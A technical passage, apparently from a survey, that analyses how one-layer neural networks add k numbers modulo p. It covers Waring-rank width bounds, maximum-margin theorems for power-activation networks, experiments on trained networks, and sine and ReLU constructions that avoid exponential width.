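Both constructions use the sign patterns of Step 1, so the difference comes from Step 2. Li and colleagues expand cos(2πζ(s − q)/p) into products of sines and cosines. For two operands, with the factor 2πζ/p left out, this is

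cos(a₁ + a₂ − q) = cos a₁ cos a₂ cos q − sin a₁ sin a₂ cos q + sin a₁ cos a₂ sin q + cos a₁ sin a₂ sin q.

With k operands there are 2^k such products, and each needs 2^(k−1) neurons. Because a sine is a cosine shifted by 90°, using all these products amounts to giving each operand either of two phases independently and running through all 2^k combinations. This cancels the flipped signs, but moving all the phases together also cancels them and needs only k + 1 settings. Choosing the phases independently therefore makes the network 2^k/(k + 1) times as wide, which is 4/3 for two operands and 16/3 for five.

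Li and colleagues note that their bound may not be the tightest. They designed the weights to reach the largest possible margin. For four operands and p = 47, their theorem requires 2,944 neurons, and they trained a network of that width. The smaller construction needs 920.

The exact widths grow in proportion to p, while the random-phase width hardly depends on p. For two operands and p = 97, the exact construction has 288 neurons, but networks with 192 random-phase neurons averaged 100.00% accuracy. Fewer neurons are enough because a network can rank the right answer first without cancelling all the noise.

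If the correct answer only has to score highest, frequency 1 alone is enough, so 6 neurons can add two numbers for any p, and 16 can add three. With random phases at a single frequency, the estimate for adding two numbers with p = 23 was about 1,600 neurons. However, using only frequency 1 gives the correct answer as small a lead over neighbouring answers as any single cosine does.

### A lower bound from algebra

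Step 1 can't be done with fewer neurons. A neuron with the activation z^k computes the k-th power of a weighted sum, so the step means writing z₁z₂…zₖ as a combination of such powers. The smallest number of powers needed is called the Waring rank of the product.

Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2011), in *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials*, found this number for every product of powers of variables. If the exponents are b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₖ, the rank is (b₂ + 1)(b₃ + 1)…(bₖ + 1). In z₁z₂…zₖ all exponents are 1, so the rank is 2^(k−1). Ranestad and Schreyer had already covered the case of equal exponents, and *Waring decompositions of monomials* (2012) gives another proof of the general formula. The result holds even when complex weights are allowed, so real weights can't give a smaller number.

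Comparing derivatives shows why the number must grow so fast. Differentiating z₁z₂…zₖ with respect to half of its variables (rounding down if k is odd) leaves the product of the others. Different choices of variables leave different products, none of which is a combination of the rest. But differentiating the k-th power of a weighted sum gives a multiple of the same lower power, whichever half is chosen. A combination of r powers can therefore produce at most r independent results, so r must be at least the number of ways to choose half of the variables. For k = 2 to 5, this lower bound is 2, 3, 6 and 10, compared with true ranks of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

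Carlini and colleagues find the exact number by translating each way of writing the product as a sum of powers into a set of points, one for each power. They prove that every such set has at least 2^(k−1) points. They then show that this number is enough by using the points (1, ±1, …, ±1), which are the sign patterns of Step 1.

Marchetti and colleagues conclude that isolating the product requires a width of order 2^k, so the exponential factor in their formula is optimal in this sense. The bound applies to a single hidden layer with the activation z^k that isolates one product exactly for arbitrary values of the variables. Other activations and deeper networks can avoid the exponential width.

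The bound also does not show that the other two factors, k + 1 and (p − 1)/2, are necessary. Carlini and colleagues prove only that a sum of products with no variables in common needs at least as many powers as the product that needs the most on its own. This leaves open whether products at different frequencies could share neurons.

If all wrong answers must score exactly the same, the required width grows with p. The logit vectors for the p different answers then span p − 1 dimensions, even after subtracting their average. A network with H neurons can only combine H output vectors, so H must be at least p − 1. For p = 23, this lower bound is 22 neurons, well below the 66 in the table.

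### Two operands: six, four or three neurons per frequency

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2025) studies two-operand networks with squaring that minimise the squared error over all pairs. One family of exact solutions has six neurons per frequency, or 3(p − 1) in total, which matches the formula above with k = 2. One member of this family has the same three phases and two sign patterns as the construction above.

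Tian also found a solution with four neurons per frequency. One version has these phases:

| Neuron | Operand 1 | Operand 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 90° | −90° | 0° |
| 3 | 0° | −90° | −90° |
| 4 | 90° | 180° | −90° |

The output phase is again the sum of the input phases in each row (in the last, 270° is the same as −90°). Of the eight unwanted cosines that a two-operand neuron produces, these four neurons cancel seven. With ω = 2πζ/p, they add up to

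2cos(ω(a₁ + a₂ − q)) + 2√2 · cos(ωq − 45°).

The second term raises or lowers the logit of each answer q by an amount that doesn't depend on the operands. Its amplitude of 2.83 is larger than the signal's 2, so the four neurons alone would often choose the wrong answer. An adjustable constant added to each logit would cancel this term, but these networks have none.

Tian solves this by keeping six neurons at one frequency and using four at each of the others. The squared sums of the six neurons add up to 6 for all operands. Adding a fixed pattern to their output weights therefore shifts the logits by fixed amounts, which can cancel the offsets from all the other frequencies. The network has 2p neurons in total, or 46 for p = 23, so 66 is not the minimum for an exact network with two operands.

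Training finds both kinds of solution. Tian trained networks with 512 neurons on 90% of all pairs, for p = 23, 71 and 127. Around 95% of the four-neuron and six-neuron groups split into the simpler parts the theory predicts. Among those, the share of four-neuron groups rose from 47% at p = 23 to 83% at p = 127. Stronger weight decay also increased the share of smaller groups, until it was so strong that all the weights shrank to zero.

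Three neurons per frequency are enough if the network doesn't have to be exact. Keep the phases 60°, 120° and 180° but leave out the second sign pattern, so that both operands always have the same weights. The neurons at one frequency then add up to

3cos²(ω(a₁ − a₂)/2) · cos(ω(a₁ + a₂ − q)).

This is the case that He and colleagues analysed, with false peaks at 2a₁ and 2a₂ once the network sums over all frequencies. For p = 23, such a network has 33 neurons. When training with squared error for p = 7, Tian found exactly six neurons at each frequency, and exactly three after removing the part of the loss that penalises cosines such as cos(ω(2a₁ − q)).

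Three neurons at a single frequency are enough to give the correct answer the largest logit for every pair. The factor in front of the last cosine is never negative, and for odd p it is never zero, so it changes the size of the logits but not their order. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the correct answer 1 has a logit of 1.17 and the wrong answer 0 has a logit of 0.73. On some inputs, however, the margin is tiny. With p = 23 and operands that differ by 11, the correct answer's logit is about 0.0005 higher than those of its neighbours, compared with 0.11 for the six-neuron version.

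Leaving out the sign patterns also works for three operands, according to a direct calculation that is not in these papers. With four neurons at every frequency and the phases from Step 2, the logit of q depends only on how many ways three draws from the operands, with replacement, can add up to q modulo p. For any prime p ≥ 5, more of these draws give the correct sum than any other value. This network needs 44 neurons for p = 23, compared with 176 for the exact network.

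The shortcut fails with four operands. For the operands 0, 0, 1 and 2 and any prime p ≥ 7, the correct answer 3 and the wrong answer 2 can each be reached in 56 of the 256 possible ways, so they tie. The Waring bound doesn't determine how the smallest width for correct ranking grows with k.

### Training networks of different widths

Marchetti and colleagues tested how wide a network must be in practice with 2,205 training runs. They varied the number of operands from 2 to 6, the modulus from 2 to 22 and the width from 18 to 378 neurons in steps of 18. Every training step used 1,000 newly drawn inputs, so the runs measure whether a network can fit the task rather than whether it generalises from few examples. A run ended when the squared error had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps.

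The resulting charts show the final loss for each modulus and width, with a line at (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊p/2⌋. Marchetti and colleagues describe this formula as consistent with the observed scaling. In the figure caption, they call it a theoretical lower bound for perfect learning and mention quadratic activations, but in the appendix they derive it as a *sufficient* width for the activation z^k.

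The appendix must be right about the line, because some networks with fewer neurons are exact. For two operands and p = 21, Tian's mixed solution is exact with 42 neurons, while the line is at 60. For p = 2, Step 1 alone is enough because parity is a product of signs, so six operands need 32 neurons, while the line is at 224. The word "quadratic" also can't be right for every k, because squaring fails at any width for three or more operands.

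The runs also provide less evidence about many operands than about few. For k = 6, the line exceeds the largest tested width for every modulus above 3, so only 18 of the 441 runs were on or above it. For k = 5, 66 of the 441 runs were. These runs can show that networks below the line have difficulty, but they barely test whether networks above it succeed.

Below the line, Marchetti and colleagues found an intermediate range of widths in which networks performed well without learning the task exactly. They attribute this to partial solutions, with too few neurons to cancel all the unwanted terms. Training in this range was often unstable. They suggest a possible link to work by Martinelli and colleagues (2025), who showed that pairs of neurons can together approximate a gated linear unit, which multiplies one function of the input by another.

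A partial solution may still give the right answers, because the 99.9% target is much stricter than requiring the correct answer to rank first. For p = 21, each of the ten frequencies accounts for a tenth of the initial loss, so a network that learned nine of them perfectly would still have 10% of the loss left, but it would rank the correct answer first on every input.

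## Testing whether the weights have the largest possible margin

Networks that always add correctly can still differ greatly in the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong logit. With two operands and p = 23, the gap falls to about 0.0005 on some pairs in the three-neuron network with one frequency, but is 34.5 on every pair in the exact network with 66 neurons. Part of this difference arises because more neurons or larger weights make all the logits larger. The margin is the smallest gap over all inputs after the weights are scaled to a fixed norm, which removes this effect of size.

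*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that for two operands the networks with the largest possible margin are made of cosines. Li and colleagues extended the proof to k operands.

### Why training should favour a large margin

As with the amplitude α, multiplying all the weights by R multiplies every logit by R^(k+1), so the network is called homogeneous of degree k + 1.

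Scaling the weights doesn't change the predictions, but it does change the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, which is small when the correct logit is far above the others. If the correct logit leads by m at norm 1, the loss at norm R is roughly e^(−R^(k+1)·m). For two networks whose smallest leads at norm 1 are 0.002 and 0.001, the worst losses when R^(k+1) reaches 10,000 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, so halving the margin makes the worst loss about 22,000 times larger.

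A penalty on the norm keeps R finite. Suppose training minimises

average cross-entropy + λ · norm.

As λ gets smaller, R at the minimum gets larger and the loss depends more on the worst inputs alone. Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma (2019) proved that, for a homogeneous network and any norm, the margin of the weights that minimise the penalised loss approaches the largest possible margin, γ*, as λ goes to zero. The only condition is that γ* is positive, meaning that some network classifies every input correctly. Both papers rely on this theorem.

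### The L(2,k+1) norm

The theorem allows any norm, but the proof for modular addition needs a particular one. Put all the weights of a neuron, its k input tables and its output weights, into one list of (k + 1)·p numbers. Let ℓᵢ be the ordinary Euclidean length of this list for neuron i. The L(2,k+1) norm of the network is

(ℓ₁^(k+1) + ℓ₂^(k+1) + … + ℓ_H^(k+1))^(1/(k+1)).

Because the exponent k + 1 matches the degree of the network, a neuron can be replaced by two copies, each scaled by 2^(−1/(k+1)), without changing the total output or the norm. The same split would raise the Euclidean norm of all the weights, which ordinary weight decay penalises, by 23% for k = 4.

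### An upper bound for every network

The margin is hard to maximise directly because it depends on two worst cases, the highest wrong logit for each input and the input where the correct logit leads by the least. The proof replaces both with averages. It defines the average lead as the correct logit minus the average of the p − 1 wrong logits, averaged over all p^k inputs. The margin can never exceed the average lead, because the highest wrong logit is at least the average wrong logit and the smallest lead is at most the average one.

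The network's average lead is the sum of its neurons' average leads, because each logit is a sum of the neurons' contributions and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The margin does not add up this way because it involves a maximum. A neuron can have a positive average lead and still be wrong on many inputs. The single neuron from the first example, with p = 7, ζ = 1 and all phases 0, scored a wrong answer 0.47 higher than the correct one for the operands 3 and 5, but its average lead over all 49 pairs is 0.58.

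Let M be the largest average lead of any neuron of length 1. By homogeneity, a neuron of length ℓ has an average lead of at most M·ℓ^(k+1). The network's average lead is therefore at most M·(ℓ₁^(k+1) + … + ℓ_H^(k+1)), which equals M when the L(2,k+1) norm is 1. So M is an upper bound on the margin at every width, and finding it only requires optimizing one neuron.

### The best single neuron

The neuron computes (u₁(a₁) + … + uₖ(aₖ))^k and multiplies it by the output weight w(q). Expanding the power gives a sum of products. Any product that lacks one of the operands adds nothing to the average lead, by the same averaging argument that rules out linear networks, so only k!·u₁(a₁)·…·uₖ(aₖ) remains.

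Now write every table as a sum of cosines, one for each frequency ζ from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Let r₁(ζ) to rₖ(ζ) be the amplitudes in the k input tables and r₀(ζ) the amplitude in the output weights, with phases φ₁(ζ) to φₖ(ζ) and φ₀(ζ). Any constant part of a table can be dropped, since it adds to the length without adding to the average lead. Li and colleagues do the calculation with complex Fourier coefficients. In terms of cosines, their result is

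average lead = (k!·p / (2^k·(p − 1))) · Σ r₀(ζ)·r₁(ζ)·…·rₖ(ζ) · cos(φ₁(ζ) + … + φₖ(ζ) − φ₀(ζ)),

where the sum runs over the frequencies. It contains no products that mix frequencies. Each operand enters once through its own table and once through the correct answer, and two waves of different frequency average to zero over a full set of residues.

The phases are easy to choose. They don't affect the length of the neuron, so the best choice makes every cosine equal to 1. That requires

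φ₁(ζ) + … + φₖ(ζ) = φ₀(ζ),

which is the phase rule of Gromov's construction and of its extensions to k operands. There it was a device for making the phases cancel in the wanted term. Here it follows from maximising the lead.

The amplitudes compete for a limited budget. A cosine of amplitude r has squared length r²·p/2 over the p residues, so in a neuron of length 1 the squares of all the amplitudes add up to at most 2/p. Let R(ζ) be the part of this budget spent at frequency ζ. The arithmetic–geometric mean inequality states that a product of non-negative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. Applied to the k + 1 squared amplitudes at one frequency, it gives

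r₀(ζ)·r₁(ζ)·…·rₖ(ζ) ≤ (R(ζ)/(k + 1))^((k+1)/2),

with equality only if all k + 1 amplitudes are the same.

It remains to divide the budget among the frequencies. For k ≥ 2 the exponent (k + 1)/2 is greater than 1, so concentrating the budget pays. A neuron that splits it equally between two frequencies reaches only 71% of the best average lead for k = 2, 50% for k = 3 and 25% for k = 5. The best neuron spends everything at one frequency, and it makes no difference which. Setting R(ζ) = 2/p there gives every table the amplitude √(2/((k + 1)·p)), and the average lead becomes

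M = 2·k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2)).

### Combining neurons until the bound is reached

So far M is only an upper bound. To show that M is the maximum, the proof needs a network in which the averages equal the worst cases they replaced. Every neuron must be one of the best neurons, all wrong answers must tie on each input, and all inputs must have the same lead.

Li and colleagues use their exact construction, in which each neuron has a single frequency and the neurons have equal amplitudes and the right phases. For any input, the wrong answers all get the same output, and the correct answer leads them by the same amount on every input. (Their paper gives the sum of cosines for wrong answers as 0 instead of −1/2, but this error doesn't affect the tie.) The margin of this network at norm 1 is therefore exactly M, and γ* = M.

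Conversely, if a network of norm 1 has margin γ*, every inequality in the argument must be an equality. So each neuron with nonzero weights has a single frequency, equal amplitudes and phases that add up correctly, and on every input the network's logits for the wrong answers are all equal. Since the output weights of such neurons average to zero, the logits must be γ*·(1 − 1/p) for the correct answer and −γ*/p for the others. Networks with the largest margin can have different weights and widths, but after scaling to norm 1 they all compute the same function.

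This is also why every frequency must appear. The spike at the correct answer, as a function of the possible answer q, contains all (p − 1)/2 frequencies at equal strength, and each neuron can supply only one. The equal strengths also imply that the sum of ℓᵢ^(k+1) over the neurons at a frequency is the same for every frequency, which is slightly stronger than the theorem's statement that each frequency has at least one neuron.

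### How large γ* is

For k = 2, the formula gives γ* = 4/(6^(3/2)·(p − 1)·√p). Morwani and colleagues write the constant 4/6^(3/2) ≈ 0.272 in the equivalent form √(2/27). The next table gives γ* for two to five operands. Its last column gives the norm a network with the largest margin needs for the correct answer to lead by 1.

| Operands k | γ* | γ* for p = 23 | Norm for a lead of 1, p = 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
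| 2 | 0.272 / ((p − 1)·p^0.5) | 2.58 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.188 / ((p − 1)·p) | 3.71 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.152 / ((p − 1)·p^1.5) | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.139 / ((p − 1)·p²) | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 |

γ* falls by a factor of 216 from two operands to five. The constant accounts for a factor of about 2 and the power of p for a factor of 110. This power arises because a table of fixed norm spreads its weight over p entries, each about 1/√p in size. The wanted term multiplies k + 1 such entries, so each additional operand shrinks it by another factor of √p.

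Logits grow as the (k + 1)-th power of the norm, so a small increase in the norm makes up for a much smaller γ*. The fall in γ* therefore doesn't mean that larger sums need larger weights. The last column declines slightly, but each k uses a different norm, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. γ* is useful for comparing networks with the same k and p, but much less useful for comparing the difficulty of different tasks.

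### Which of the earlier networks reach γ*

The theorem by Li and colleagues assumes at least 2^(2k−2)·(p − 1) neurons. This width is sufficient but not necessary, because the smaller exact network by Marchetti and colleagues also reaches γ*. This point is in neither paper, but it follows quickly from the proof. All the tables in the smaller network are cosines of amplitude 1, and each neuron has one frequency and obeys the phase rule. Every neuron is therefore a best neuron, and together the neurons give all wrong answers the same logit and every input the same lead, which is all the proof requires.

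A direct calculation confirms that the weights have the largest possible margin, γ*. For k = 2 and p = 7, the network has 18 neurons and the correct answer leads by 9 − (−1.5) = 10.5. Each neuron has squared length 3 × 7/2 = 10.5, so its cubed length is 34.02, and the cubed lengths of all 18 neurons sum to 612.4. Dividing the lead by this sum gives 0.01714, the same as 0.272/(6·√7). For general k, the lead is (k + 1)!·p/4, each neuron has squared length (k + 1)·p/2, and the quotient simplifies to the formula for γ*.

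A network can be correct, or even exact, without reaching γ*. All the networks in the next table add two numbers modulo 23 without mistakes. The percentages come from the formulas for the networks' logits and are not in the papers.

| Network for k = 2, p = 23 | Neurons | Margin as a share of γ* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six neurons at every frequency | 66 | 100% |
| Three neurons at every frequency, same phases for both operands | 33 | 50% |
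| Lookup table, two neurons for every pair | 1,058 | 28% |
| Six neurons at frequency 1 | 6 | 3.5% |
| Three neurons at frequency 1 | 3 | 0.03% |

The cosine networks in this table consist entirely of best neurons, so each has an *average* lead of γ* at norm 1. They differ only in how evenly they spread this lead over inputs and wrong answers. With three neurons at every frequency, the false peaks at 2a₁ and 2a₂ cut the margin to γ*/2.

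A network with random phases also combines good neurons unevenly. Each of its neurons has the best possible form, except the few with constant tables. But one wrong prediction makes the margin negative, so a network with 99% accuracy has a negative margin even though its average lead is close to γ*. As the width grows, the noise fades and the margin approaches γ* from below.

Tian's mixed solution for two operands is exact, but its margin is below γ* for a different reason. The pattern it adds to some output weights contains other frequencies, so the neurons with those weights no longer have a single frequency.

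The lookup table comes from Morwani and colleagues, who use it to show that a correct network need not contain waves. It has two neurons for every pair of operands. One has a single nonzero weight in each of its tables, and the other is the same with two signs flipped, so their sum responds only to that pair. The 28% figure assumes that all nonzero weights have the same size, which gives this design the largest margin possible without changing which weights are zero.

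With k operands, a similar table needs 2^(k−1) neurons for each of the p^k inputs. The same calculation gives it a margin about (p/2)^((k−1)/2) times smaller than γ*, or 138 times smaller for k = 5 and p = 23 with a small correction included. Cosine neurons have an advantage that grows with every operand, because each one contributes to the average lead across all inputs, while a stored entry helps with only one.

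### The parallel theorem for parity

Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for sparse parity, where the answer is the parity of k bits at fixed positions among n. They write the bits as +1 and −1, so the parity is the product of the k relevant ones. The network has the activation z^k, two outputs and at least 2^(k−1) neurons. Its largest L(2,k+1) margin is

γ* = k! · √(2·(k + 1)^(−(k+1))),

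which is 0.54 for k = 2 and 0.61 for k = 4.

The proof has the same structure but needs no Fourier step. Averaging over all inputs removes every term except the product of the relevant bits. A weight on an irrelevant bit increases the norm without increasing the lead, so it must be zero. By the arithmetic–geometric mean inequality, the weights on the k relevant bits must then have the same size, equal to the length of the neuron's output weight vector. The sign of the output is the product of the signs of the input weights, so the 2^(k−1) sign patterns that isolate a product for modular addition solve this problem on their own.

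Neither γ* nor the width depends on n, and adding irrelevant bits doesn't change the best solution. The theorem covers only that solution, not the search for the relevant positions. Setting p = 2 in the formula for modular addition doesn't give the parity value, because that formula assumes an odd p and one-hot inputs, whereas here each bit is a single number.

### Comparing the theorem with trained networks

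The most direct test is to measure the margin during training. Morwani and colleagues did this for two operands with p = 71, using a network of 500 neurons with squared activations and a small L(2,3) penalty. They trained it for 40,000 steps of gradient descent, doubling the learning rate ten times because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The margin levelled off at the predicted value of 4.61 × 10⁻⁴. After training, nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and all the frequencies were present across the network.

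They ran the same kind of test for the parity of 4 out of 10 bits, using 40 neurons, five times the number the theorem requires. The margin again approached its predicted maximum, and the largest neurons had weights of equal size on the four relevant bits and weights near zero on the other six.

For more operands, the evidence is about the form of the weights. Li and colleagues trained three networks, each with exactly the width in their theorem, on half of all inputs.

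| Operands k | Modulus p | Width H | Neurons per frequency, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 97 | 1,536 | 32 |
| 4 | 47 | 2,944 | 128 |
| 5 | 23 | 5,632 | 512 |

The results agreed with the theorem in all three cases. The share of each neuron's Fourier power at its strongest frequency was low at random initialisation and close to 1 after training. Plots of randomly chosen neurons show weights that lie on cosine curves, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

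The even spread of neurons across frequencies is weaker evidence than the fact that each neuron has a single frequency. With 128 neurons per frequency, assigning each neuron a frequency at random would also produce a nearly even spread. All three networks also had the theorem's full width, so the experiments don't show what happens in narrower networks.

Single frequencies also do not prove by themselves that training maximises the margin. Marchetti and colleagues derive them from the early stages of training with squared error, without using margins. When the initial weights are tiny, each neuron first turns in the direction that correlates best with the target and then grows. For one-hot inputs shifted to mean zero, this correlation equals the neuron's average lead up to a constant factor, so the same neurons maximise both. Their theorem on the order of learning assumes an encoding in which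 some frequencies are stronger than others, whereas one-hot inputs make all frequencies equally strong. The measured margins for two operands and for parity are therefore more specific evidence for the margin explanation than the shape of the weights is.

Li and colleagues also looked for waves in one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads. They trained on sums of three numbers with p = 61, four with p = 31 and five with p = 17. Each attention head has a matrix that sets how strongly one position in the input draws on another, depending on what the two positions contain. In the heads they plotted, the entries of this matrix followed a cosine wave along both the rows and the columns after training.

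The theorem doesn't predict this resemblance. Attention passes its scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a transformer isn't homogeneous in the way the proof requires. The plots also show only a few randomly chosen heads, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is.

### Where the theorem stops

The proof depends on the power activation z^k, which supplies the product of all k operands and makes the network homogeneous of degree k + 1. ReLU networks behave similarly but not identically. Morwani and colleagues trained one on two operands with an ordinary Euclidean penalty and found that a typical neuron had about 90% of its power at its strongest frequency, compared with almost 100% with the squaring activation. An ideal square wave has 81% of its power at its main frequency. Wang and colleagues proved that wide ReLU networks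 with random phases predict correctly, but this doesn't show that their margin is the largest possible, since a correct network can have a margin far below the maximum.

The theorem also depends on its unusual norm. With the activation z^k and the Euclidean norm, the average lead is largest when a single neuron has all the weight, and one neuron can't be right on every input. The upper bound still holds, but no network reaches it, so it can't be used to identify the best network. Morwani and colleagues give this as their reason for matching the norm to the degree of the network. The theorem for z^k therefore doesn't cover ordinary weight decay, even when the trained weights look as predicted.

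The theorem also takes the margin over all p^k inputs, while most experiments train on a fraction of them. On a small enough training set, γ* is no longer the maximum. A lookup table that stores only N training inputs has a margin of k!/((k + 1)^((k+1)/2)·N) on them, which exceeds γ* when N is below (p − 1)·(2p)^((k−1)/2). For two operands and p = 71, this threshold is about 834 of the 5,041 pairs. The table gives every answer a logit of 0 on unseen inputs, so a large margin on the training set doesn't guarantee generalisation. Cosine networks can also have a margin above γ* on a small set, so the threshold doesn't estimate how many examples a network needs.

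The link between training and the margin holds only for the *global* minimum of the penalised loss, in the limit of a vanishing penalty, and gradient descent may stop elsewhere. Morwani and colleagues cite results that come closer to describing actual training. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed that once the loss of a homogeneous network is low enough, further training without a penalty moves the direction of its weights towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Vardi and colleagues (2022) showed that such a point need not be the global maximum. Chizat and Bach (2020) proved convergence to the global maximum, but only for infinitely wide networks of degree 2, while a network with the activation z^k has degree at least 3 when it adds two or more numbers. None of these results gives the number of training steps needed to learn to add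 k numbers. Li and colleagues say that their theorem offers intuition for the weaker grokking they saw at larger k but can't fully explain it.

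## Choosing another activation or more layers to avoid exponential width

The exact networks need exponential width because of their activation, z^k, not because of the sum itself. With this activation, isolating the product of k cosines takes at least 2^(k−1) neurons, which is the product's Waring rank. Other networks avoid forming the product this way. Some add the operands first and then reduce the total modulo p, while others add only two numbers at a time.

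Write T for the ordinary sum a₁ + … + aₖ, which lies between 0 and k(p − 1).

### Two sine neurons

In the power networks, the tables are waves and the activation multiplies them. Huang and Li use tables that are straight lines and let the activation supply the wave. Their two neurons have the same table at every operand position:

- neuron 1: 2πa/p
- neuron 2: 2πa/p + π/(2k).

Adding up k entries gives 2πT/p in the first neuron and 2πT/p + π/2 in the second, because the k small shifts add up to a quarter turn. A quarter turn changes a sine into a cosine, so the neurons output sin(2πT/p) and cos(2πT/p). With output weights sin(2πq/p) and cos(2πq/p), the logit of answer q is

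sin(2πq/p)·sin(2πT/p) + cos(2πq/p)·cos(2πT/p) = cos(2π(T − q)/p).

This is the cosine at frequency 1. For the operands 3, 5, 6 and 4 with p = 7, the sum T is 18 and the neurons output −0.43 and −0.90. The correct answer, 4, gets a logit of 1, and its neighbours 3 and 5 get 0.62.

The construction works for any number of operands and any modulus, prime or not. On every input, the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest by 1 − cos(2π/p), which is 0.037 for p = 23 and doesn't shrink as k grows.

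Using more frequencies widens this lead. Huang and Li also describe a network with 2p sine neurons, in which the correct answer scores p and every wrong answer scores 0. For odd p, p − 1 neurons are enough to give all wrong answers the same score, because frequencies ζ and p − ζ duplicate each other and frequency p adds the same constant to every logit. For any number of operands, this width matches the lower bound derived earlier.

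Comparing neuron counts slightly overstates the sine's advantage, because as T runs from 0 to k(p − 1), one sine neuron goes through almost k full waves, while a ReLU neuron bends only once.

### One bias for every length

The shift π/(2k) adds up to a quarter turn only when there are exactly k operands. If a network built for two operands receives four, the shift becomes a half turn and the second neuron outputs −sin(2πT/p). The logit of q is then

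sin(2πT/p) · (sin(2πq/p) − cos(2πq/p)).

T affects only the size and sign of this expression, so the network can predict at most two different answers.

A bias, which is a constant that a neuron adds once per input rather than once per operand, solves the problem. If both neurons use the table 2πa/p and the second has a bias of π/2, the same two neurons can add 2 numbers or 800.

Without a bias, Huang and Li come close to perfect accuracy with (p − 1)/2 neurons for odd p. Neuron ζ computes sin(2πζT/p) and has output weights sin(2πζq/p). The logits are p/4 for the correct answer, −p/4 for its negative modulo p and 0 for the rest. If the correct answer is 0, every neuron outputs 0 and all answers tie. The network is therefore right on a fraction 1 − 1/p of inputs at every length, or 95.7% for p = 23. For even p, all answers also tie when the correct answer is p/2, so the fraction is 1 − 2/p.

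### How many ReLU neurons are necessary

For ReLU networks with shared embeddings, Huang and Li prove that getting every input of length k right requires

H ≥ (k − p)/(p + 2).

Their proof uses a sequence of inputs that starts with k zeros and changes one zero to a one at each step. After s changes, T equals s, so the correct answer cycles through 0, 1, …, p − 1. Each neuron's summed input is linear in s, so its ReLU output has at most one bend. The logits are therefore piecewise linear in s, with at most H bends.

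At every change, the correct answer moves from some r to the next residue, so the difference logit(r) − logit(r + 1) must go from positive to negative. Each bend can touch at most two of the k changes, so at least k − 2H changes happen on a straight piece, where the difference must cross zero. There are only p such differences, and each can cross zero at most once on each of the H + 1 straight pieces. So k − 2H ≤ p(H + 1), which rearranges to the bound.

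The bound is weak at practical sizes. It doesn't constrain the width when k ≤ p, and for 811 operands with p = 97 it requires only 8 neurons. But it grows without limit as k increases, with or without biases, so no ReLU network of fixed width can be exact at every length. A network of two sine neurons with a bias can.

Without biases, a ReLU network can't be exact at two input lengths that differ modulo p. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies all its logits by the same number and leaves the prediction unchanged. With shared embeddings, the network's input depends only on how many times each number appears, so the input for four ones is 4/3 times the input for three ones. Both get the same prediction, but for p = 5 the correct answers are 4 and 3. The same argument applies to all-ones inputs of any two lengths with different remainders modulo p. It guarantees at least one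 mistake but doesn't show that mistakes are common.

### Adding k numbers with 2k ReLU neurons

ReLU networks don't need exponential width either. The following construction is not taken from any of the papers cited here, but it is closely related to published ones. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) computes parity in a single transformer layer by summing the bits with attention and then reducing the sum modulo 2. *AttributionLab* (2023) includes a hand-built, five-layer ReLU module that finds x mod N by repeated subtraction.

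With one hidden layer, the network needs these neurons:

1. One neuron with the table a outputs T.
2. One neuron with the constant table 1/k outputs 1.
3. For every j from 1 to k − 1, a pair of neurons outputs ReLU(T − jp + 1) and ReLU(T − jp). The constants come from subtracting (jp − 1)/k or jp/k from every table entry.

Because T is a whole number, the difference within pair j is 0 when T is below jp and 1 from jp onwards. Subtracting p for each of these steps gives the remainder

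r = T − p · Σⱼ [ReLU(T − jp + 1) − ReLU(T − jp)].

There are enough pairs because T is always below kp. The output weights then give answer q the logit

2qr − q² = r² − (q − r)².

Since r² is the same for all answers, the logit is highest at q = r, and it exceeds the next highest by exactly 1 on every input. The logit is linear in r, so the output layer can compute it directly. The output weights for answer q are 2q on the first neuron, −q² on the constant one, and −2pq and 2pq on each pair. This uses 2 + 2(k − 1) = 2k neurons in total.

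For k = 3 and p = 5, this gives six neurons, and T ranges from 0 to 12. The table shows the sums just before and after each wrap, and the largest sum.

| T | ReLU(T − 4) − ReLU(T − 5) | ReLU(T − 9) − ReLU(T − 10) | r | Logits of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 | 0, 7, 12, 15, **16** |
| 5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | **0**, −1, −4, −9, −16 |
| 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 | 0, 7, 12, 15, **16** |
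| 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | **0**, −1, −4, −9, −16 |
| 12 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 0, 3, **4**, 3, 0 |

The exact power network for the same task has 32 neurons. For ten operands and p = 23, it has 61,952 neurons, compared with 20 for the alternative.

A network that uses the operands only through T can't be much narrower than 2k neurons. Between two bends, every logit is linear in T, so the values of T at which a given logit is largest form a single interval. The correct answer repeats every p sums, so each linear piece can cover at most p consecutive sums. There are k(p − 1) + 1 possible sums, and H neurons create at most H + 1 pieces, so for k ≤ p the network needs at least k − 1 neurons. Tables that aren't linear might allow fewer, and Huang and Li's bound doesn't rule that out.

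The small width requires large, accurate weights. For k = 5 and p = 23, a neuron in the first pair can contribute −89,056 to the logit of answer 22, and its partner cancels all but −1,012 of that. An error of one part in 89,000 in that neuron's output weight would shift the logit by 1, enough to erase the correct answer's lead.

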